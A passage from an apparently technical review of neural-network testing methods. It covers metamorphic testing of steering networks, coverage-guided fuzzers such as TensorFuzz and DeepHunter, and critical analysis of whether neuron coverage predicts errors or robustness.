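The tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. The recorded test missed 150 of the 224 failed drives, about two thirds. In one missed drive, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. The group's 2019 study of Autumn and Chauffeur had found disagreement in 44% and 34% of 50 scenarios.

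Of the 76 failures on recorded images, 74 also occurred when the network was driving. But the networks failed in 83% of all drives, so about 63 matches would be expected by chance, which weakens the evidence that large errors on recorded images are dangerous. The study also averaged errors over whole sequences, so it does not show how often the single-image violations that DeepTest and DeepRoad count would lead to an accident.

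Recorded tests are much faster than simulated drives, one of which could take 20 to 30 minutes. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore looked for conditions, such as certain roads or weather, in which the recorded test would be enough. They found none that predicted agreement between the recorded and simulated tests with a probability above 71%.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also rejects average prediction error as a guide to a car's behaviour, because nobody can trace how small errors add up to a failure. Both it and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compare tests on stored images to unit tests in ordinary software, which check one component on its own. Such tests can reveal a badly trained network before the more resource-intensive simulated drives begin. *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* presents AsFault,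 which generates virtual roads for those drives to challenge a car's lane keeping. AsFault does not need a metamorphic relation, because leaving the lane is a failure in itself, much like a crash in fuzzing.

However, networks can behave differently on simulated and real roads. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated image sequences with similar real ones, Chauffeur's average error differed by more than 2.5° in about a third of the pairs, compared with fewer than 5% for the other two networks. Researchers now study the gap between simulated and real driving in its own right, for instance in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

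### Finding relations automatically

DeepTest and DeepRoad use hand-written relations, mostly of the simplest kind, which require the output to stay the same. More informative relations require more knowledge of the task. For ordinary programs, researchers can extract some of this knowledge from the code and its tests. MR-Scout (2024) derives relations from developers' existing test cases, and MR-Coupler (2026) generates metamorphic tests by analysing how functions depend on one another.

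A steering network has no separate functions of this kind, so a language model's general knowledge of roads and traffic is an attractive alternative. *AutoMT* (2025) presents a system of language-model agents that automates metamorphic testing for driving systems. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys both the use of language models in metamorphic testing and the use of metamorphic testing on language models.

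Automation makes it easier to propose relations, but people still have to check them. For example, the plausible relation that mirroring a road image should reverse the steering angle may not hold in a country where people drive on the right. The mirrored image shows the car on the wrong side of the road, so it is unclear whether the car should follow the bend or move back across. One false relation, applied to thousands of images, could produce thousands of false alarms. Where recordings exist of people driving the same road in different conditions, testers can at least check whether the drivers' steering fits the proposed relation.

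## Fuzzing trained networks

DeepTest's greedy search, which kept an altered road image only if it activated new neurons, was already a simple kind of fuzzing. In 2018 and 2019, researchers built more general fuzzers for networks, modelled on those that had found many serious bugs in ordinary software.

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the usual loop as an algorithm. The fuzzer has a queue of seed inputs, each with an "energy" that determines how often the fuzzer picks it. Until time runs out, it repeats these steps:

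1. Pick a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its energy.
2. Alter the seed, for example by adding noise or following the network's gradient. If the result exceeds the permitted changes, move it back within the limits.
3. Run the network on the altered input and record the output and activations.
4. Check whether the input covers anything new, such as a neuron that no earlier input activated.
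5. Apply the oracle. For a classifier, this usually means checking that the label has stayed the same.
6. If the input covers something new or fails the check, add it to the queue and set its energy. Save failures in a separate list as well.

Suppose the tester sets the reward for new coverage at 1 and for a failure at 5. An input that earns both has an energy of 6, so the fuzzer picks it six times as often as one that earns only the coverage reward.

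The fuzzer uses coverage only to choose which inputs to alter further, not to decide whether an output is wrong. If an altered image covers something new, the fuzzer can keep it in the queue and alter it again, even if the network still classifies it correctly.

### TensorFuzz

Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain designed *TensorFuzz* to compare each input's activations with the closest ones stored so far. The tool treats the input as new and keeps it if the straight-line distance between them exceeds a limit *L*. They found that it was often enough to record the network's raw class scores or the layer just before them.

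For example, suppose a network outputs two scores, *L* is 1, and the two stored inputs produced (2, 1) and (5, 5). If an altered image produces (2.5, 1.2), the fuzzer discards it because it is only 0.54 away from the first stored input. If an altered image produces (2, 3), the fuzzer keeps it because it is 2 away from the nearest stored input. The distance is calculated from all recorded neurons together, so it can also detect a new combination, such as the clown's nose and red colour, after other images have activated each neuron separately.

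Odena and Goodfellow first used the tool to find numerical errors, such as when a computer returns "not a number" (NaN) for an undefined result like 0/0. Detecting a NaN requires no labels, because it is never a right answer. The researchers trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless loss formula. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered a NaN. In all ten runs, the fuzzer found an image that did, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Following a gradient would not obviously have helped, because there is no simple way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

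Random search also failed to find new disagreements between the 32-bit digit classifier and its 16-bit copy, though it made as many alterations as the fuzzer. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a lot if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but Odena and Goodfellow believed that nearly all such images still had a clear label.

In a third experiment, they fuzzed a small network that writes Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The fuzzer deleted, added or replaced characters in the opening text to try to make the network produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours it got the network to produce six of them, while random search got one. They ran each method only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Both methods also made the network repeat words.

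These comparisons suggest that guidance helps, but they may overstate how much of the benefit comes from coverage. Odena and Goodfellow do not specify whether the random search could build on its own altered inputs. If it always started again from the original image, it added noise to each image only once, while the fuzzer could add noise many times. The change from independent additions of noise grows with the square root of their number, so 100 additions typically change a pixel ten times as much as one, provided the total change is not limited. A fairer comparison would use a fuzzer that keeps the same number of altered inputs but chooses them at random.

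The NaN experiment also suits this kind of coverage unusually well. A careless loss formula typically fails when the class scores are extreme, for instance because it takes the logarithm of a value that the computer has rounded to zero. A fuzzer that keeps images with unfamiliar scores is likely to move towards such extremes. It might have no such advantage in finding a digit that the network misreads with ordinary scores.

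The 2019 version of *TensorFuzz* combines the fuzzer with property-based testing, in which the user specifies a property that the outputs should always have.

### DeepHunter and its limits on mutation

DeepHunter, which Xiaofei Xie and colleagues presented in 2019, changes images in ways that a person can see. It can shift, scale, shear or rotate them, or alter their brightness, contrast, sharpness or noise. The tester can choose among five coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and the finer ones from DeepGauge.

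Repeated changes can make an image unrecognisable, so DeepHunter allows only one geometric change, such as a rotation, between the original seed and any of its descendants. Changes to pixel values can accumulate, provided they affect only a few pixels or change each pixel only slightly. With limits of 2% of the pixels and 20% of the brightness range, for example, the fuzzer could change up to 15 of a digit image's 784 pixels by any amount. If it changed more than 15 pixels, it could change each by at most 51 of the 255 brightness levels. Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of the altered images kept their original meaning.

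DeepHunter also tries to avoid returning to the same few seeds. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, give its rule for the probability *P* of selecting a seed *s* that the fuzzer has already altered *g*(*s*) times:

*P*(*s*) = 1 − *g*(*s*)/γ while *g*(*s*) < (1 − *p*min) · γ, and *p*min after that

If γ is 20 and *p*min is 0.1, the probability falls from 1 for a new seed to 0.5 after ten alterations, and stays at 0.1 from the eighteenth onwards. TensorFuzz, by contrast, strongly favours the inputs it added most recently. According to Vekariya and colleagues, DeepHunter's own evaluation showed that its rule raised coverage and found failures better than the alternatives, including uniform random selection. This supports DeepHunter's way of choosing seeds, but does not show how the fuzzer would perform without coverage.

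### Other ways to steer the search

DeepXplore and DLFuzz use fixed rules to choose which neurons to activate. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, which changes the rule during testing. Lee, Cha and colleagues report that ADAPT found more adversarial inputs and reached higher coverage than earlier techniques. In the DLFuzz experiment, by contrast, opposite fixed rules raised coverage by similar amounts.

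*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes two tools that change how the fuzzer combines alterations. DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to look for sequences of alterations that maximise coverage. DeepEvolution works with a population of alterations and searches for better ones.

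Themis, by Huang and colleagues, replaces the coverage measure as well. For each neuron, it estimates the distribution of changes in output caused by rain or another disturbance. Huang and colleagues argue that these changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Coverage is the share of neurons whose estimates have settled. They argue that at 100% coverage, the tester has missed only a tiny share of the disturbances that cause errors.

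This argument is doubtful, because a tester can know how much each neuron varies without having tried the combination of neurons that causes an error. Huang and colleagues report that Themis found 3.78 times as many faults as four earlier techniques, but they counted the faults when each technique had reached 100% by its own measure. Neuron coverage can reach 100% after a handful of images, so part of the difference may be due to how long each technique ran.

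Zhang and Sui mainly wanted to make fuzzing faster. Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once, so their fuzzer carries out every stage of the loop on a whole batch. It also scales each alteration to the permitted range. If one pixel may vary by 0.1 and another by 0.5, a setting of 10% gives steps of 0.01 and 0.05. They report up to 40 times as many inputs as a fuzzer that handles one at a time, and four times as many violations, in the same running time. The gain comes from speed and step size, so it is not evidence for or against the value of the coverage signal.

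### A new branch and a new activation

In an ordinary program, taking a new branch can lead a fuzzer to code it could not reach before. Suppose a museum's program crashes on ticket codes that begin with VOID, and it checks the four letters one at a time. If each character has 256 possible values, random codes need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to cause the crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects when the first letter is right, because the program moves on to the second check. It keeps that ticket code and alters it further. If it changes one random character at a time and always continues from the best ticket code so far, it needs about 1,000 attempts per letter, or roughly 4,000 in total.

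Many real programs have similar barriers. *Zest*, by Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues, describes programs that convert the raw input into an internal structure, then check that structure and run their main logic. Fuzzed inputs tend to fail early in this process, so an input that gets further is worth keeping.

A network has no such barriers, because it computes every neuron on every run. Activating a new neuron makes no further computation reachable. The closest equivalent is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero, which keeps small changes in its inputs from reaching later layers. But the other neurons in the layer usually pass on information about the same pixels, so a fuzzer is unlikely to get stuck as it would at the first letter of VOID.

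A classifier's scores also change gradually. If an alteration lowers the score of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.90, the fuzzer has moved closer to an error, whether or not a new neuron became active. Gradient attacks exploit this directly. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Yan and others that a coverage-driven method was less effective than such attacks. Coverage should therefore be most useful for finding failures that occur without gradual warning, such as a NaN.

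Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment with NLC tests the value of coverage feedback more directly than those in *TensorFuzz*, because their unguided fuzzer could build on its own altered images. The fuzzer produced more misclassified images when guided by NLC than when unguided, but far fewer when guided by neuron coverage, probably because it soon ran out of new neurons to activate and discarded most of its images.

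### What different criteria cost

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria in a modified version of DeepHunter: three based on individual neurons, three versions of surprise coverage, and latent space class dispersion (LSCD). LSCD measures how far an input's activations in one layer lie from the average for its class. They combined each criterion with three ways of choosing seeds and ran all 21 combinations on four image datasets, giving 84 configurations of 15,000 iterations each. The fuzzer started from all test images the network classified correctly and added effects such as fog, rain or blur. They did not use DeepHunter's strict limits on pixel changes, which they considered too restrictive for effects like weather.

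The running times differed enormously. Averaged over the datasets, a run took 128 minutes with LSCD, about 19 hours with neuron coverage, and more than two days with *k*-multisection coverage. The results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, show how little the extra time achieved:

| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Running time | Neuron coverage reached | *k*-multisection coverage reached |
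|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 40 hours | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 156 hours | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| LSCD | 2 hours | 66.2% | 79.8% |

On all four datasets, the fuzzer guided by neuron coverage reached the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven, even though its search is supposed to maximise it. This may be because Vekariya and colleagues measured coverage only on the misclassified images, so a criterion that led to more of these could score higher because the set was larger.

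They recommend LSCD and two of the surprise measures, which achieved results similar to the other criteria's with less computation. However, these measures hardly work as coverage criteria in the fuzzer, because it does not check whether earlier tests have already explored the same region. It keeps an image if it is more surprising than its parent or, with LSCD, further from the centre of its true class. With LSCD, the fuzzer therefore pushes images away from their correct class, which is close to searching for errors directly.

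The study also has no configuration without coverage guidance. If seven such different signals lead to similar results, the alterations themselves may account for most of those results, and a fuzzer that measured no coverage would need even less computation. Only a run without guidance could test whether this is so.

How seeds were chosen made a clearer difference. With TensorFuzz's method, only 7% of the original images led to a misclassified image, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's. Vekariya and colleagues raised the share to 78% by capping how often the fuzzer may alter descendants of the same original. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the cap hardly helped (49% compared with 48%). The researchers suspect that many SVHN images never lead to new coverage. But SVHN supplied 24,166 seeds, so if each iteration alters one seed, 15,000 iterations could have reached at most 62% of them.

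Finally, they retrained the networks on the misclassified images from one criterion and tested them on the misclassified images from the others. Average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with little difference between criteria. It started low because the fuzzer had selected these images for being misclassified. On the original test images, accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average. With TensorFuzz's way of choosing seeds, it fell by 43 points on CIFAR-100, which Vekariya and colleagues attribute to retraining on variations of too few images.

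They treat the original test set as an independent check because they did not retrain on it. But the fuzzer made all the retraining images by altering photographs from that set, and the images from the other criteria came from the same photographs. Retraining therefore exposed the networks to altered versions of many of the test images, and the improvement may be smaller on photographs the fuzzer never used.

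## Whether higher coverage goes with more errors found and better models

The case for coverage rests on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that finished test suites with higher coverage contain more inputs that the network gets wrong. The second is that a tool that tries to raise coverage finds more errors than one that does not. The third and most ambitious is that retraining on coverage-driven tests produces a better network.

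For ordinary programs, these claims support one another, because a test can only reveal a fault in code that it runs, and fixing the fault improves the program. For networks, one claim can be true without the others. A tool might find many errors because it distorts images heavily, and retraining on distorted images may not help with other images.

Since 2019, several groups have tested the claims separately. Most of their evidence counts against neuron coverage and its variants, but some of the experiments are less conclusive than their summaries suggest.

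### How suite size creates a correlation

Suppose a tester divides each neuron's range into 50 sections, and every image is equally likely to land in any of them. The network misclassifies 5% of all images, wherever they land, so coverage has no connection with errors. On average, 20 images cover 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the sections and include one error, while 100 images cover 87% and include five. Four such suites might look like this:

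| Suite | Images | Coverage | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 31% | 2 |
| B | 20 | 35% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 85% | 6 |
| D | 100 | 89% | 4 |

Across the four suites, the Pearson correlation between coverage and the number of errors is 0.86, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line. Yet B has higher coverage but fewer errors than A, as does D compared with C. If the tester uses the share of misclassified images (10%, 0%, 6% and 4%) instead of their number, the correlation is close to zero, at −0.06.

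The early experiments on DeepGauge and surprise coverage had this weakness, because adding adversarial examples also made the suites larger. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, compared adding adversarial images with adding the same number of ordinary ones, for one network, ResNet-20. A suite of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 58.5% *k*-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. The difference between the last two figures is too small to mean much, but the rise in coverage clearly did not depend on the new images being adversarial.

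### Suites of equal size

Chen, Yan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that held suite size fixed. They used nine networks, including two that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words. For each network, they produced as many adversarial inputs as there were ordinary test inputs. They then drew 500 suites for each combination of network, method of attack and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), mixing the two kinds of input in a random proportion each time. They correlated coverage with the share of adversarial inputs and with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. These shares differ because the network gets some adversarial inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong.

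Neuron coverage and the four DeepGauge criteria tested did not generally show even a moderate positive correlation with either share. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds its highest value in training, did best of the five. Surprise coverage did better, and its likelihood-based version had a moderate or stronger positive correlation for more than half of the networks, though the results were unstable. The researchers left out the criteria modelled on MC/DC because those take too long to compute on large networks. The group later revised the paper as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

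This is good evidence against using structural criteria to grade suites that contain adversarial inputs. The advantage of surprise coverage is harder to interpret. Adversarial inputs often produce unusual activations, so a suite with more of them will tend to cover a wider range of surprise values. This could explain the correlation even if surprise coverage is no better at revealing ordinary mistakes.

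Chen, Yan and colleagues also tried suites of only ordinary inputs, on which good networks make few mistakes. If a digit classifier is right 99% of the time, a suite of 100 images contains one error on average, and more than a third of such suites contain none. The number of errors then depends so much on chance that even a useful criterion would correlate only weakly with it.

### Adding coverage to an attack

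Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two adversarial attacks to test what happens when a tool tries to raise neuron coverage and cause errors at the same time. The attacks were Carlini and Wagner's and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than a fixed limit back within that limit.

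In its modified form, Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the change δ to an image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

α · *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ div(outₗ(*x* + δ), *U*), summed over layers *l*

Here *h* is the network and *y* is the correct label. The first term is small when the network gives the wrong answer, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The third term, the regulariser, measures how far the activations in a layer are from a uniform distribution *U*, in which all neurons are equally active. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 0 or to a power of ten from 1 to 100,000.

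They measured the distance from *U* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, suppose four neurons account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a layer's total activation. The divergence from equal shares of 25% is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 · 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.45

If each neuron accounts for 25%, the divergence is 0. Reducing the divergence shifts activation from strong neurons to weak ones, some of which may then pass the coverage threshold.

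The researchers generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Each suite contained 100 images, so suite size could not distort the results, and all classes were equally represented. For every combination of network, attack and threshold, the researchers correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the network got wrong.

They also assessed how natural the images looked, using two automatic scores that compare images by the features a separate network extracts. Finally, they measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes:

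evenness = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *C*

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers naming class *k* and *C* is the number of classes. The result is 1 if the network names every class equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer. They regarded a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong:

| Quality of the suite | Correlations | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 64 | 2 | 33 |
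| Natural appearance | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 64 | 3 | 21 |

The only two strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and errors (0.76 and 0.75) came from the same digit network under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under PGD, that network's correlations at the same two thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. Because the correlation varies so much between attacks, neuron coverage is a poor predictor of errors.

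Harel-Canada and colleagues go further and conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer errors found, but their figures hardly support this. At thresholds above 0, the correlations averaged over the networks were between −0.08 and 0.09, practically no relationship. One network, ResNet56, had five positive correlations between 0.52 and 0.59. The 64 results are also far from independent, because the researchers measured the same suites at all four thresholds.

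The regulariser may have biased the results against coverage. As its weight, λ, rose from 0 to 100,000, the attack was optimised less for causing errors, and the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Since a larger λ also tends to raise coverage, comparing suites with different λ values can produce a negative correlation even if coverage has no effect on errors. Suite size creates a spurious positive correlation in much the same way in the earlier example. Comparing suites with the same λ would avoid this problem.

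The regulariser also raises coverage in an unusual way, by making each image activate all the neurons in a layer more evenly. A suite can instead cover the same neurons with different images that each activate only a few. DeepXplore is closer to this second approach, since it picks one inactive neuron at a time. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on suites generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found only one strong positive correlation, between DeepTest's coverage and the spread of answers. This makes it less likely that the regulariser alone explains the lack of a link. But many of the images from these tools were completely white and still carried the original steering angle, so they are not a good basis for judging coverage either.

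Despite the possible bias, the fall from 65% to 35% is useful to someone searching for errors, because it shows how much the extra goal can weaken the search. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, found an even larger effect. They defined coverage by how evenly each neuron's activations fill its range over a batch of images, and added this measure to PGD with a weight of 100. This weight was so heavy that the attack largely stopped causing errors, and a classifier of house numbers got 90% of images right, compared with only 24% under ordinary PGD.

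The claim that higher coverage makes the network's answers less balanced is weaker still. Only 21 of the 64 correlations with evenness were negative, and the average was positive for both attacks at every threshold. A separate experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues gives better evidence of a problem. They altered 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as eights. Ordinary eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so making an image resemble an 8 is an easy way to increase coverage.

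### Fuzzing or following the gradient

Coverage-guided fuzzers don't have to use gradients. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared one of them, DeepHunter, with PGD. PGD uncovered errors more effectively, usually with smaller changes to the images. Effective adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage.

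Yan, Tao and colleagues compare DeepHunter's heavily altered images to inputs that a program's rules don't allow. If a program that expects a date crashes when given unrelated text, we learn little about its quality. This objection is fair for some images, but a rotated or blurred photograph can be a reasonable test even if many of its pixels differ from the original.

Yang and colleagues repeated the study on a larger scale in 2022, using nine networks and four datasets, including satellite photographs from EuroSAT. They also added the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler attack that takes one step along the gradient. The gradient attacks again found errors more effectively.

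These comparisons show that gradients are useful, but they do not isolate the effect of coverage. DeepHunter and PGD differ in how they alter images, how they choose the next alteration and how large a change they allow. A coverage-guided fuzzer can do worse than PGD and still do better than it would without coverage guidance. It can also find many errors for reasons unrelated to coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that this explained earlier successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout the regions that coverage criteria distinguish, so a search aimed at causing errors could find them almost anywhere.

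Yuan and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the fuzzer the same and changing only the guidance. A search guided by their own measure, NLC, did better than an unguided search, while one guided by neuron coverage did worse. Whether searching for coverage helps therefore depends on the measure. They cite the poor record of neuron coverage as a reason for developing a new one.

### Does retraining on these tests help?

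For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which gave them 100 networks.

They estimated robustness in two ways. The first, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change. For a fully connected layer, it is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. A neuron with weights 2 and −3 has a sum of 5, so changing each input by up to 0.01 can change its result by at most 0.05. For a simple network, the estimate is the product of its layers' constants. The second, the CLEVER score, indicates how far an image can change before the network's answer might change.

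Dong, Liu and colleagues first ran the standard test set on every network and compared coverage with robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER scores (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. But because the test set was always the same, this compares networks rather than test suites. If most of a network's neurons respond to almost any image, every suite will reach high coverage on it, whether or not the network is robust.

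The researchers also made a comparison that is more relevant to retraining. For each retrained network, they calculated how much adding the adversarial examples to the test set had raised coverage, and how much robustness had changed. None of the coverage gains went with a gain in robustness, and on CIFAR-10, a larger gain in top-*k* coverage went with lower CLEVER scores.

With only 33 retrained CIFAR-10 networks, however, Kendall's τ would have to exceed about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak correlation. The researchers also didn't select any of the adversarial examples based on coverage. They suspect that retraining helps unreliably because it can change the whole network, while fixing a bug usually changes only a small part of a program.

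Yan, Tao and colleagues generated a large number of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training data. They repeated this until they had added 2,500, retraining the network on each of the ten enlarged sets. Coverage kept growing, but robustness did not steadily improve with it. They also compared twelve versions of the coverage criteria with eleven measures of robustness and of the attacks, and found no correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative.

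Coverage had little room to grow in this experiment because the original training data already reached 100% neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and over 98% by some other criteria. The added images also equaled only about 3% to 5% of the training data. Most importantly, the experiment did not include networks retrained on the same number of images chosen without regard to coverage.

Yang and colleagues divided the generated images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, then retrained networks on one group or the other. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than in another, showed no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks. This is the most direct evidence against using coverage to choose images for retraining. In 2026, Vekariya and colleagues likewise found little difference between networks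 retrained on images from fuzzers that used different coverage criteria.

But the images from coverage-guided fuzzers may still be useful as a group. Yan, Tao and colleagues found that retraining on PGD's examples protected networks against PGD but not against DeepHunter's alterations, and that the reverse was true of retraining on coverage-driven examples. They suggested this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, whereas PGD only adjusts pixel values.

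Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of DeepHunter that could only slightly change pixel values. Training against gradient attacks still did not repair the failures this version found, so the kind of alteration cannot be the whole explanation. A developer who tests only with PGD will therefore miss some weaknesses that a fuzzer can find, but this result does not show that the fuzzer needs coverage to find them.

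Piat and colleagues used coverage differently, as an additional goal while training on ordinary images. They then attacked the networks with PGD. The table shows the share of images that each network still classified correctly:

| Training | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary, with coverage as a goal | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| On PGD examples | 88% | 91% | 71% |
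| On examples from PGD with coverage added | 65% | 54% | 34% |

They conclude that neuron coverage is not relevant for measuring or improving robustness. That seems too harsh, because adding coverage to ordinary training roughly doubled accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most one percentage point. However, training on PGD examples worked much better, and adding coverage to the PGD attack made that training less effective, probably because it weakened the attack.

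In the table, the clothing classifier trained on PGD examples got 91% of the attacked images right, compared with 86% of the unaltered ones. A strong attack should not make a network more accurate, so the 91% probably overstates the classifier's robustness. In any case, the experiment tested coverage as a training goal, not as a way to choose tests.

### What a weak correlation leaves open

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the sole goal of a search, though they say they are not claiming it is useless. They recommend combining it with other goals, such as natural-looking images and varied answers. DiffGAN similarly searched for disagreements with variety as a second goal.

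Most of these studies used adversarial examples to represent errors, which is convenient because an attack can produce thousands of them and their labels are usually known. But a coverage criterion is meant to measure how much of a network's behaviour a test suite exercises, and altering images to cause errors does not necessarily make a suite more varied. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues similarly questioned in 2026 why adversarial examples should raise coverage at all. If they are right, the weak correlations are better evidence about adversarial examples than about how criteria perform on ordinary images.

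Controlling for suite size is necessary, but it also makes correlations harder to find. If neuron coverage is close to 100% for every suite, it has almost no variation to correlate with errors. In the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the regulariser raised the coverage of one network, DenseNet121, by at most 0.06% of its original value at a threshold of 0. The correlation of −0.83 they report for this network and threshold under Carlini and Wagner's attack is therefore based on tiny differences in coverage, but it still counts as one of the 33 negative results.

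For ordinary programs, the more favourable evidence came from studies with a different design, in which researchers chose tests one at a time to raise coverage and compared the resulting suite with a random one of the same size. The equivalent for neural networks would be to choose unlabelled images that raise coverage, label them, and check whether they reveal more errors than randomly chosen images. Yang and colleagues came close by separating images that raised coverage from those that did not, but they compared the retrained networks rather than the number of errors in each group.

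The studies are also hard to combine because they used different settings. For *k*-multisection coverage, Yan, Tao and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 10 sections, whereas Chen, Yan and colleagues used 1,000, which makes high coverage much harder to reach. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues call for more standardised evaluation.

Nearly all the experiments also count wrong answers regardless of cause. Fifty misclassified, altered copies of one badly written 4 count as fifty errors, while five images misclassified for five different reasons count as five. A criterion that favours varied tests will look poor by this count, even if it exposes more separate weaknesses.

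## What counts as a fault in a trained network

In the museum's ticket function, the fault is the mistaken comparison, and correcting it gives every twelve-year-old the right price. A trained network has no such line of code to correct, so researchers have used "fault" to mean several different things. A coverage measure can perform well under one definition and poorly under another.

Suppose a developer sets out to train a digit classifier on forms from two countries, and people in one of them write 7 with a crossbar. A mistake in the loading script leaves out that country's forms. The trained network misclassifies 40 of the 60 crossed sevens in the test suite, all as 2s.

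| Possible meaning of "fault" | In the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | a plain 7 that the network reads as a 1 after an attacker has slightly changed its pixels | as many as the attacker cares to make |
| Misprediction on a natural input | a crossed 7 that the network reads as a 2 | 40 |
| Group of mispredictions with one cause | the crossed sevens that the network reads as 2s | 1 |
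| Mistake in training code or settings | the slip in the loading script | 1 |

Most studies of coverage have used adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that developers understand faults more broadly and include errors in their code and badly chosen settings. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) similarly define a network as faulty if it is inadequate for its task because somebody made an error while developing or training it.

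By that definition, the 40 misread sevens are symptoms of a single fault. A classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly may have no fault if 99% is good enough for the task. Human mistakes and groups of mispredictions do not always match one to one. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, can cause errors of every kind, and a network can confuse sloppy 1s and 7s even when nobody made a mistake.

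### Adversarial examples in every region

Code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs which exercise the same part of a program either all fail or all succeed. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that adversarial examples break this assumption for neural networks.

In 2019, Zenan Li and three colleagues at Nanjing University had based a broader objection on the same observation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Structural criteria divide the space of possible activations into many small regions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, whereas the available natural inputs were very sparse. For example, 100 neurons that are each either active or inactive have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and 10,000 test images can produce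 at most 10,000 of them.

If an attacker can find an adversarial example in almost any region, testers can infer little about a region from one correctly classified image in it. The prevalence of adversarial examples also led Li and colleagues to suspect that earlier tools succeeded because they searched for errors, not because they reached high coverage. In their first experiments with natural inputs, they found no correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.

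That paper was short and its experiments were preliminary, but its results fit the later finding that a fuzzer did worse with neuron coverage than without guidance. The sparseness of natural inputs is a serious problem for DeepCT, which counts combinations of neurons, but not for neuron coverage, which counts each neuron separately.

### A rebuttal based on input data

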